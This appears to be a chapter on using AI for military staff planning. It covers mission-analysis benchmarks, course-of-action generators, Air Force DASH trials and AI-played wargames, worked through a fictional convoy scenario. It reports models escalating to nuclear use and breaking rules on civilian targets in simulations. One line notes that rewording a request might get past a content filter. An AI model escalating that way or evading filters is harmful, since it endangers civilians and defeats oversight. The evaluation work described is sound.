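The models did best where they could carry over an instruction from the packet, and worst where they had to work out what the commander would need to decide and know. Scale Labs found a similar weakness in software tasks. Models that did well with complete information did much worse when they had to notice that something was missing and ask for it.

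About 60 percent of the missed requirements were plain omissions. Fewer than 2 percent involved incorrect or unsupported statements, although the keyword rules used to sort the failures left 28 percent unclassified. An officer could check every sentence of such a brief against its source, find no errors, and still miss most of its problems.

The Gulf Guardian packet included a table of seven governments that had offered help or agreed to receive refugees. In one brief, Claude Opus 5 cited that part of the packet three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners", so a planner would not know which embassies to call. The planner can easily fix this by following the citation to the names. It is harder to see that the same brief never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban regime. The model had all the facts it needed to explain this, and it listed the regime's weaknesses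 in one section and recommended publishing evidence of the killings in another, but it did not connect them.

The models also made, on average, between three and five of the experts' listed mistakes per brief, about half of them critical. Mistakes were especially common in the section on known facts, where models made 44 percent of those listed. In one crisis, the intelligence summary attributed an attack to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, and the graders penalised any brief that called this confirmed. Such an error is particularly harmful in mission analysis, because planners stop looking for evidence about something they believe they know. A brief with few mistakes can still be incomplete. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, 3.1 per brief, but came only fifth on the overall score.

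Some of the omissions came from the 3,000-word limit. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed it, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.70. But even in briefs that never reached the limit, the models met only 28 percent of the requirements on the commander's information needs. Telling a model to reason for longer changed its score by at most 0.08, and sometimes lowered it.

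### How far to trust the scores

The benchmark has no human-written briefs for comparison. A planning team needs a week or more to write one, and the researchers had their experts work on the test items instead. A score of 0.57 therefore cannot show whether a model does better or worse than a staff, especially one that is tired and has only five hours.

Human staffs struggle with some of the same parts. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *FY 24 Mission Command Training Program Key Observations* (2025), staffs in large US exercises made too little use of the commander's information requirements and did not develop enough alternative plans. The US Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision-Making in LSCO* (2023) similarly reports that staffs failed to supply the information commanders needed for their decisions. Pitts once asked a battalion's intelligence officer, operations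 officer and executive officer what decisions their commander was likely to face, and got three different answers. The weakness is therefore not unique to AI, and the officers reviewing an AI draft may overlook the same things as the model.

Experts disagree about what a good brief contains. To test the AI judge, four trained planners graded the same 190 item verdicts. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they split two against two on 26 verdicts. On the other 164, the AI judge agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time. Adding it to the panel as a fifth grader left agreement almost unchanged, at 0.41. This is reasonable evidence that the AI judge grades about as consistently as a planner, although planners are not very consistent.

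The count of mistakes is less reliable than the count of omissions. In the sample of critical mistakes, the AI judge marked the mistake as present 45 percent of the time, while the planners did so only 9 percent of the time. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the gap to confusing wording, since a "pass" on these items meant that the brief contained the mistake, and they corrected 13 items before grading the benchmark. Even so, the figure of three to five mistakes per brief is a rough estimate.

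MA-Bench also covers only one step of American joint planning, which mostly concerns larger operations than opening a road. Its packets contain a dozen prepared documents, which are easier to use than the two hundred field reports a real staff might receive, some of them wrong and others a day late. A British or Polish staff might put different items on the list.

All but one of the researchers work at Scale AI, which holds the Pentagon's Thunderforge contract for planning software. The company could benefit from a test that suggests planning is a task for AI, or that ordinary models need extra software to do it adequately. Scale AI has released the packets, test items, briefs and verdicts, so others can check the work. Judges from two other AI companies ranked the models in much the same order.

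AI companies have released newer models since the test, and these will probably score higher. In the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.4 by about 0.12. Newer models may still fail mostly by omission, because omissions made up between 54 and 66 percent of the missed requirements for every model tested, strong or weak.

AI models did better on an easier test. Faculty at the US Army War College (2026) gave four commercial models the college's final oral examination, and no examiner failed any of them. But an oral examination rewards good answers to the examiners' questions, while a staff doing mission analysis also has to work out which questions to ask.

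### When the model stops writing

The provider's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs mid-sentence. The filter stopped all five briefs on one crisis and four of five on another, and the model gave no message explaining why. The shortest brief had only 101 words. The model scored 0.43 with the nine briefs included and would have scored 0.51 without them, level with Claude Opus 5.

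An average score hides this problem from a staff, because the model worked normally on eight of the crises and was nearly useless on the other two. At Kelm, reports about mines or a discussion of how the fighters could attack the convoy might trigger a filter. If the draft stops at two in the morning after five of its twelve parts, the staff loses the time it had planned to save. If another program copies the unfinished text into a neat template, the staff may not notice that parts are missing.

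A headquarters should therefore test its model on realistic missions beforehand, using the same version and settings it will use in the field. It also needs a second model or an officer ready to take over. Rewording a request might get it past a filter, but a staff with five hours should not count on that.

### Reviewing an AI-written mission analysis

Given these results, the review needs to differ from ordinary proofreading. Nobody has yet tested the following procedure as a whole, but each check addresses a failure seen in the benchmark or in exercises.

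1. Before anyone opens the draft, the operations and intelligence officers each write down the three to five decisions the commander is most likely to face. They do this first because people who start from an AI draft may stay too close to it. They then compare their lists with each other and with the draft.
2. Someone checks that the draft has all its parts and that the last sentence is finished.
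3. For each decision, the staff writes down what the commander needs to know, who will find out, and by what time. At Kelm that means the strength of the bridge, the engineers, and 7 p.m. on Wednesday. If a decision has no information attached to it, or a piece of information has no decision, something is probably missing.
4. An intelligence officer traces every statement about the enemy to a report and adds its date and source. Pitts recommends separate colours on the map for what the staff knows about the enemy and what it is guessing. A claim without a confirmed report moves out of the facts. It becomes an assumption if planning depends on it, and otherwise a question for the scouts.
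5. Each section chief takes the most important facts in their field and asks what follows from them. The U.S. Army teaches a "3-column drill" for this: fact, meaning, recommended action. An AI draft may well fill the first column and leave the other two empty, giving the number of reliable trucks but no advice to ask for more.
6. Where the draft uses a general phrase such as "local partners" or "available engineers", an officer opens the cited document and puts the names and numbers back.
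7. If there is time, the staff asks for a second draft from scratch and looks for points that appear in only one of the two. Another of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian did name all seven governments. Two drafts can still share a gap, so their agreement proves little.
8. Someone who will have to carry out the plan reads the result, since it was a company commander who caught the gap in the rehearsal Pitts described.

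The staff can also ask for two versions of the analysis, a long one for the section chiefs to search and a short one for the commander. The long version recovers some of what the word limit cut, but somebody then has to read it and decide what belongs in the short one.

With only half an hour for the review, the Kelm staff should start with the decisions and the unconfirmed reports. A missed deadline for choosing the road could leave the hospital without power, while a missing name would only mean a phone call on Wednesday.

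## Generating and checking courses of action

When the Kelm staff finishes its mission analysis, it has about six hours left to develop plans and write the order, since the wargame and the commander's decision will take another five. Software can produce a page of plans in seconds, but finding out which of them would work takes much longer.

### From inputs to a ranked list

A planning program needs the mission, a map, a list of friendly units with their positions and equipment, and whatever the staff knows about the enemy. At Kelm, the staff would enter the two roads, the engineers, the escort companies, Saturday's sighting near the bridge and eight fuel trucks, including the one the division lent to replace the truck with the cracked axle. The program can't take the villagers' dislike of armoured vehicles into account unless someone enters that too.

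The staff also enters constraints. Hard constraints are limits that no plan may break, such as the number of trucks. Preferences, such as avoiding night driving, can give way to something more important. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, describe a Chinese research system that plans simulated air strikes, and they write the planner's task as an optimisation problem:

choose the plan P with the highest value V(P), subject to G(P) ≤ K

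G(P) stands for the resources and time the plan requires, and K stands for the limits on them. At Kelm, K includes eight trucks and 24 hours.

The program then generates candidate plans, either by searching combinations of options or by writing text. Suppose the staff allows two roads, 24 possible departure hours, one to four escort companies, and an optional feint. That makes 2 × 24 × 4 × 2 = 384 plans, and a search program can test them all. It cannot propose carrying the fuel across the river by boat unless the staff lists boats as an option. A language model might propose boats, since it does not work from a fixed list, but it might also assign them more fuel than they can carry.

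The next step is to check each plan's feasibility against the hard constraints. The Chinese system does this with a set of fixed rules. When a plan fails, the checker returns the specific violation to the planning model, which repairs that part and resubmits the plan.

The program ranks the plans that pass. Huang and colleagues use a weighted score:

score = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × losses and ammunition − λ₃ × deviation from the planned routes

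Somebody has to choose the weights (the λs), and the choice can reverse the ranking. Suppose one plan succeeds in 80 percent of simulated runs at a cost of 0.5, and another succeeds in 70 percent at a cost of 0.1. With weights of 1 for success and 0.2 for cost, and no deviation, the first plan scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.68. If the weight for cost rises to 0.5, the second plan scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.55. The commander should decide how many losses a better chance of success is worth, and so should see the weights.

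Finally, the commander comments on the plan and the software revises it. Suppose the Kelm commander says "Keep two trucks back as a reserve". A language model will readily rewrite the plan that way, but the remaining six trucks can carry only 15,000 of the 20,000 gallons the town needs. The feasibility check therefore has to run again after every comment.

### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army's research laboratory, describes an early test of a language model in this role. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a written mission, the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every unit. A standing instruction included a few lines of doctrine and required the model to give each friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. Another version used a model that could also read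 a map image.

The system returned a named plan, a short explanation, a command for each unit and a sketch with arrows. The instructions required the explanation to argue that the plan passed four of the Army's five tests for a course of action, all except completeness. But the model wrote this argument itself, and Goecks and Waytowich describe no separate check before a person saw the plan.

The plans were tested in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The friendly side gained 10 points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its own units that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed.

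The model then received two rounds of human comments on each plan, with the same wording for every plan. One comment was an instruction to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other was to send the scouts to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups to advance on the enemy artillery.

The researchers generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Even without comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods, one of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. Comments raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4 percent below the average score of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

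That small gap understates the difference in results because, under these rules, losing a friendly unit and destroying an enemy one cancel out. A win with heavy losses can therefore score nearly as well as one with few. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemies. The expert could also steer every unit throughout the game with a mouse and keyboard, whereas COA-GPT's units followed their opening command to the end. The comparison therefore mixes the quality of a plan with the ability to change it. A better test would have had the expert write a plan and then not intervene during the game.

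The enemy was also simplistic, as Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge, with ground units that drove to fixed positions and aircraft that flew a fixed patrol. The human comments contained good tactical ideas, so the person who wrote them deserves some credit for the higher scores. Because the game involves little chance, the 50 runs per version effectively tested only five plans. The prompt asked for one plan at a time, so the experiment did not show whether the model could offer a commander several different plans.

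### Later systems

Newer research systems divide the work among several components. In Huang and colleagues' system, one language-model agent looks for routes, another estimates each route's losses, duration and chance of success, and a third assigns actions to bombers and fighters. After the rule-based checker has run, the finished plan goes into a two-dimensional simulator, where an opponent predicts where the attacking aircraft will go and moves its defences accordingly.

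The divided system's plans succeeded in 61 percent of runs. Plans from a single general-purpose model succeeded in 49 percent of runs with either Gemini 3.1 Pro or DeepSeek-V3, 13 percent with GLM-5 and 3 percent with Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These results support splitting up the task, although the choice of model made a bigger difference. The divided system's plans lost slightly more aircraft than Gemini's, despite succeeding more often.

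The results also depended heavily on the opponent. In the easier scenario, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's plans succeeded 67 percent of the time when GLM-5 directed the defence and 4 percent against the specially trained opponent. The 67 percent may come from as few as three runs, because every figure for the GLM-5 opponent is a multiple of one third. Even so, staff can conclude little from a success rate unless they know what kind of enemy the simulator contained.

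DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wants to completely separate judging plans from generating them, so that one fast model could assess plans from many different systems. DARPA's *SBIR*, a call for proposals that closed in June 2025, sets a target of a simulation that runs 100,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, the 24-hour operation at Kelm would take less than a second. Public results for complete systems remain scarce. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a South Korean design that combines fixed rules with learned models, and observe that military secrecy makes it hard to tell how mature such systems are.

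### DASH-2 and the figure of 400

The US Air Force has tried planning tools with serving military operators in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Each experiment gives software teams about two weeks to build tools for one kind of decision, with operators available to comment. The experiments take place in an unclassified building in Las Vegas that belongs to a battle laboratory at Nellis Air Force Base.

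DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, produced the best-known number. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people had made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software made ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a 400-fold difference in speed:

| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 3 | 10 |
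| Total time | 960 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Time per option | 320 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The software produced ten options in eight seconds, 120 times faster than the people, who took 16 minutes to produce three. Per option, the software was 400 times faster (0.8 seconds against 320), but a commander waits for the whole set, and the seven extra options help only if they are good. If an officer needs one minute to check each of the software's options, producing and checking all ten takes ten minutes and eight seconds. Even if the people's options need no checking, the software is still faster, but only by a factor of about 1.6.

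Some of the options did need checking. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of an option that used a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target under cloud, which could stop the sensor from working. Nothing in this option is invented, although the headline refers to hallucinations. The weapon exists, the aircraft can carry it and the target is within reach, so the option would look sound to a planner who didn't consider the weather.

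The task was also narrower than the term "course of action" suggests. According to an official Air Force account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), the software had to choose the best available weapon for each target. At Kelm, the equivalent would be choosing which trucks should carry the fuel, with the route, the escort and the feint still to be decided.

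Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. This is consistent with Claude's warning, because people make mistakes too. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Such a fault is easy to fix once found, but until then it can affect many options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, one person would need more than 200 hours to check both sets.

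### DASH-3 and the 97 percent

The DASH-3 experiment, in the autumn of 2025, came closer to real planning. Its "battle courses of action" start with a weapon or unit already matched to a task and add everything else the task needs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) describes the result as a web of events that ends with each participant's position after the action. A bomber's course of action might include refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences along the way.

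Six companies and one military team supplied software tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

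Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The 97 percent is one tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the others. The best of several scores tends to overstate the winning tool's accuracy. If six tools each get 90 percent of options right in the long run and each submits 30 options, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one will get 29 or more right (97 percent), even though all six are equally accurate.

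Before the timing started, the winning company had also prepared the data for its software by putting the figures into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written material. At Kelm, somebody would have to telephone about the old vehicle returns and turn the villagers' attitude to armoured vehicles into a rule. If this took two hours, the commander would get the first plan after two hours and one minute.

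The test was hard for the human operators. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and gave the operators an hour under pressure. Both the operators and the software worked from about 20 pages of documents, parts of which the operators sometimes forgot or misremembered. One airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Experienced planners working on a familiar problem would probably have scored above 48 percent. But war does give tired people unfamiliar problems, and a tool that helps them in those conditions is useful.

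The trial lasted two weeks, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 functions in the Air Force's model of battle management. If software performed all 13 in sequence, each with 97 percent accuracy and independent errors, about 67 percent of the results would be free of error.

DASH-3 did not fully test whether the tools had overcome the weakness that DASH-2 revealed. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. A lieutenant who used the tools called some of their output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This is consistent with a viability score of 97 percent, since a viable plan can still need work.

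### How the Air Force judged viability

The Air Force has not published its scoring rules, the number of plans it scored or who judged them. Richards and Arrington explain viability as whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the available forces. Henley writes in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that the organisers of an earlier experiment on the same task, in September 2024, wanted options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". The organisers also looked at completeness, meaning whether the software had considered all the available assets and had not missed good options.

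The 97 percent is therefore probably close to the result of a feasibility check with some tactical judgement added, and is not a 97 percent chance of success. A flight of bombers may have enough fuel, the right weapons and a sensible route, and still encounter an undetected missile battery.

The two published percentages also compare only machine-generated plans with human ones, even though operators worked with the tools in DASH-3. The research laboratory had planned to measure how quickly and accurately people and software decided together, and how confident the operators were in the result. Together, they could score higher than 97 percent if the operators caught the remaining errors, or lower if the operators spoiled good plans or chose bad ones.

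DASH-1, in April 2025, gives a clearer picture of teams, though on an easier task. Air battle managers had to decide which actions against something on the battlefield were possible, permitted and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that they worked through one scenario without the new tools and then similar ones with them. With the tools, they took about a seventh as long to decide on average, and the software made errors about as often as people did. Because the tools always came in the second phase, some of the gain may reflect practice. Having half the crews use the tools first could have ruled this out.

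In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools from all three experiments in a larger trial called MASH. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain recalls that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tools they could finish five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. This gain is much smaller than 400-fold, but the figure is more useful because it includes the time people spend on the task, though it is still one officer's impression. Another DASH followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes runs with and without the companies' tools, but does not give the share of plans that were viable in either case.

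### Checking a plan in the right order

A staff that receives ten plans in eight seconds needs a way to discard the bad ones quickly. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort and save those that need judgement for the plans that pass. Plans written by people should go through the same checks, since about half of them failed in DASH-3.

1. Check the hard constraints. For fuel, count the return journey as well as the trip out. For range, include radios and sensors, and ask whether they work in the forecast weather. For timing, add up the tasks that have to follow one another instead of judging each alone. For available forces, list where every unit is each hour and look for any that is in two places. Legal limits belong here too. A simple program can do most of this, but it should take its figures from the responsible staff section and not from the plan.
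2. Write down what must be true for the plan to work. For each assumption, name who can test it, by what time, and what the force will do if it turns out false.
3. Ask what would defeat each plan. If the same event would defeat two of them, the commander has less choice than the list suggests. This check comes last because repairs made during the earlier checks often make plans more alike.

Suppose the software at Kelm adds a fourth plan to the staff's three. At noon on Wednesday, a company feints at the bridge while engineers clear the hill road. Four trucks then take half the fuel through the hills, return, and bring the other half, so an ambush cannot destroy more than half the convoy. Mortars near the bridge support the feint and the trucks. A few engineers go with the feint to inspect the bridge.

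It reads well, and the reason for splitting the convoy is sensible. The hard constraints give a different picture:

| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel for the town | 4 trucks × 2 trips × 2,500 gallons = 20,000 gallons | Passes |
| Range | The mortars reach 7 kilometres, and most of the 65-kilometre hill road is farther away | Fails |
| Timing | 12 hours to clear the road + 3 drives of 5 hours = 27 hours, with 24 available | Fails |
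| Available forces | Clearing the road in 12 hours needs every engineer, so none can go to the bridge | Fails |

An officer who checked only the total amount of fuel would have passed the plan. The second load would arrive at 3 p.m. on Thursday, three hours late, even if loading and unloading took no time. The first load would arrive at 5 a.m. and might keep the hospital running, so the commander could ask the division whether half the fuel by noon would be enough. But that would change the mission, and the software should not make that change by producing a plan that misses the deadline without flagging it.

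The software can repair the plan by sending all eight trucks at midnight, removing the mortars and keeping the engineers on the hill road. The convoy then arrives at 5 a.m. with all the fuel. However, the repair also removes the bridge inspection, which the commander needs in order to choose a road by 7 p.m. on Wednesday. An officer notices this and moves the inspection to Wednesday morning, before the engineers start on the hills.

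The repaired plan passes the hard constraints, so the staff next checks the plan's assumptions. It assumes that the fighters are still near the bridge and that the villages will let the escort through. Scouts can check the fighters' position again on Tuesday, and an officer can ask the elders whether they would accept an escort without armoured vehicles. The plan also assumes that no truck will break down, because all eight are being sent and there is no spare.

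When the staff compares the options, it finds that the repaired plan is the same as one it already had, a feint at the bridge while the trucks go through the hills. The only new idea was the second trip, which the repair removed, so the staff deletes the plan. It also sees that two of its original three plans depend on the hill road, so mines or a refusal by the villages could defeat both. Moving the fuel across the river by boat would be a real alternative. It would take 364 drums of 55 gallons each, and the staff would first need to check whether the brigade has any boats.

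## Wargaming and comparing the options

The Kelm staff now has three plans that pass its checks on fuel, distance and time. The wargame adds an enemy who responds to each plan.

### One turn of the game

The first turn of the feint plan covers noon to 8 p.m. on Wednesday. For the action, the operations officer sends a company towards the bridge while the engineers start clearing the hill road. The intelligence officer, playing the fighters, reacts by leaving a few men firing at the bridge and sending thirty others into the hills to mine the stretch of road the engineers have just cleared. For the counteraction, the operations officer posts a platoon on that stretch, but has to take the platoon from the convoy's escort.

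Someone then rules on whether the fighters got through, and a recorder writes down what the staff has learned, which is that clearing the road once is not enough and that the commander may have to decide just before midnight whether to send the trucks down a road the fighters have mined again. The staff could not have found this by adding up fuel and driving times. The staff then amends the plan and plays the next turn.

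### Where AI can help

Wargaming three turns for each of the three plans would take longer than the staff has, so anything that saves time would help. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, says language models can already play a decent enemy, record what players say and help with rulings. According to the article, the biggest gain is scale, because a team can run a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions before any human plays. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory that works on US national security, is building a system in which AI agents play advisers and enemy leaders, and hopes to run hundreds of games in a few days. Another of its tools turns moves that players describe in plain language into physics-based simulations.

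The US Air Force first used its own WarMatrix system in a two-week wargame in March 2026 with more than 150 participants. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), the system recorded decisions and evidence and made rulings repeatable, while people remained central to the judging. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that the service had been looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. The players completed just over six moves, each representing 24 hours, so the game ran slower than a real war, presumably because people were still discussing each move.

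Recording is probably the safest of these jobs to hand over, because the participants can correct the notes the same evening. Running many variations is more likely to mislead. Suppose the fuel reaches Kelm on time in 900 of 1,000 runs, but every run assumes that the villages let the convoy through. If the staff puts the chance of that at 70 percent, and a refusal would stop the convoy, the chance of success is 63 percent rather than 90, and another 10,000 runs with the same assumption would not correct the error.

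A different problem with AI rulings is that the same software may rule differently the next time. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured this on 378 player actions from nine games. Each action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die reached a target number. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and changed how the umpire set the target. When an AI umpire started from a rulebook's target and could adjust it, running the same umpire again changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes. When the AI set the target freely, a second run changed 14 to 16 percent.

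If the Kelm wargame depended on nine rulings and these rates applied there, a second run would change at least one of them about three times in four with a free-ruling AI and about one time in three with a rulebook. Such changes may not show in the totals. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because the reversals went in both directions. Epstein measured only consistency, and a rulebook can be consistently wrong. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) suggests letting AI draft the rulings while a person makes the final call.

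### The first experiments, in 2024

No rulebook describes how a hostile commander will behave, so researchers have compared language models with human players. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with national security expertise and put them in 48 teams to advise the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, Chinese militia boats crowded an American carrier group, and each team recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and each team planned what to do next. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, each simulating a whole team's discussion.

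GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means there was no statistically significant difference, which does not show that the rates were equal. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when told to debate. The researchers also described every player as a strict pacifist, then every player as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the actions chosen. A staff that asked one of these models to play a cautious enemy commander and then a reckless one might therefore have seen little difference in their decisions.

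*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes wargames that models played against each other without people. In each game, the same model ran all eight invented countries, choosing each country's actions every day for 14 days from a list of 27 that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations and ran ten games for each combination, or 150 in all.

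The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score was higher at the end than at the start for every model in every situation, although most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 in a scenario that opened with no conflict. In some games, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern the researchers could predict. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2 percent of actions for the four models with safety training, and about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, which had none.

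The size of these scores depends on the researchers' scale, on which one nuclear attack counts as much as five non-violent escalations and thirty acts of de-escalation cancel out one nuclear attack. Rivera and colleagues also reported results on two other scales. They suggested that the models may have learned to escalate from academic writing on international relations, which focuses on how conflicts grow, but they did not test this.

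### Newer models

All of these models are now obsolete. Drinkall's benchmark of legal and moral risk, from October 2025, used somewhat later ones. Those models broke the rule against attacking civilian objects at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent, and their tolerance for civilian harm grew as the games went on. Drinkall's measure of the civilian casualties risked by their choices rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A staff with time for only one or two turns would not see this change.

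Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. In 95 percent of games, both sides made nuclear signals, which King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes as threatening strikes. Battlefield nuclear weapons were used in 64 to 86 percent of games, depending on the model. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. When one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated 25 percent of the time, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

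GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It used battlefield nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent of those games, whereas without a deadline it used them 17 percent of the time and never won. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other parts of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. Even so, a staff that tests an AI enemy without a deadline should test it again with the real one, which at Kelm is noon on Thursday.

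Critics doubt that such games reveal much about real crises. A reply in War on the Rocks argues that Payne's results offer little insight into nuclear conflicts that people control. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly criticises abstract scenarios and recommends concrete ones that draw on exercises with human players. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear powers played by AI and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

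*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of students rather than officers. The models and students received the same briefings and menus of actions in four crisis simulations. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round, but agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent in the second.

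Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, about as often as the models did by the second round. Two student groups might also have rarely agreed with each other, but the researchers did not measure this. Still, a wargame depends on later turns, where each side responds to what has already happened, and the models agreed with people least in those turns.

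### What a simulated enemy can show

In November 2025, fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played out an Arctic crisis against an AI acting as Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, which began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters and lasted five turns. The AI was an ordinary version of ChatGPT 4.0 with written instructions about Russian priorities. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage of the boarding. This divided the players into those who wanted to keep pressing Russia and those who feared losing the public argument.

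The attachés and outside experts on Russia found this behaviour coherent and plausible, but too rational. The AI never made a nuclear threat or a show of force out of proportion to events. Wolfe attributes some of this caution to the instructions, which subtracted points for the risk of escalation and did not describe Vladimir Putin's personality or appetite for risk.

Payne's AI leaders made nuclear threats in nearly every game, while Wolfe's AI Russia made none. The games used different models, instructions and crises, so neither result shows how Russia would behave, or how AI behaves in general. An AI enemy's behaviour depends heavily on its setup, as the Chinese air-strike simulations also showed.

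A simulated enemy is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan than for predicting what the enemy will do. If the AI playing the fighters mines the hill road again, the staff can check on the map whether thirty men could get there in time. If they could, the plan has a gap, even if the real fighters behave nothing like the model. But how often the AI mines the road depends on the model and its instructions, so 200 times in 1,000 runs does not mean the real chance is 20 percent, and the road may still be unsafe if it never happens.

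Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would not capture how odd real people are. The intelligence officer, who has never been a fighter in these hills, will also miss some of that oddness. Wolfe notes that human experts who play the enemy are scarce and bring their own biases. The staff could have the officer play the main game and the AI look for attacks that the officer missed.

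Wolfe's suggestions for improving an AI enemy would also suit a brigade. The staff should give the AI enemy a definite aim, describe its leader's temperament, and ask which other moves it considered and why it rejected them. At Kelm, the staff could describe one leader who wants to save his men and another who would lose half of them to avoid looking weak. The staff should then check that the two leaders make different moves, since the models of 2024 failed that test.

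### The decision matrix

After the wargame, the staff compares the surviving plans in a decision matrix, a table that gives each plan a score on each criterion. The staff multiplies every score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results. Suppose the Kelm staff has dropped the feint plan because it leaves too few troops to guard the cleared road. Two options remain, and each gets a score from 1 to 3, where 3 is best:

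| Option | Speed | Safety | Supply | Total with weights 3, 1, 1 | Total with weights 2, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: seize the bridge and use the river road | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 + 1 + 2 = **12** | 6 + 2 + 2 = **10** |
| B: guard the villages and use the hill road | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 + 3 + 2 = **11** | 4 + 6 + 2 = **12** |

The river road scores higher under the first set of weights, 12 to 11, and the hill road scores higher under the second, 12 to 10. The roads, trucks and fighters are the same in both cases. The weights differ only in how much the commander cares about speed compared with safety, which may come partly from an old success at another bridge. Measurement cannot determine how much danger to the convoy is worth accepting to deliver the fuel sooner.

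A briefing slide that shows only "River road 12, hill road 11" hides this judgement. Planning software can make it even harder to see by placing it in a default setting that nobody in the headquarters chose. A language model may recommend a road in a well-written paragraph without showing any weights, though its answers still depend more on some factors than on others.

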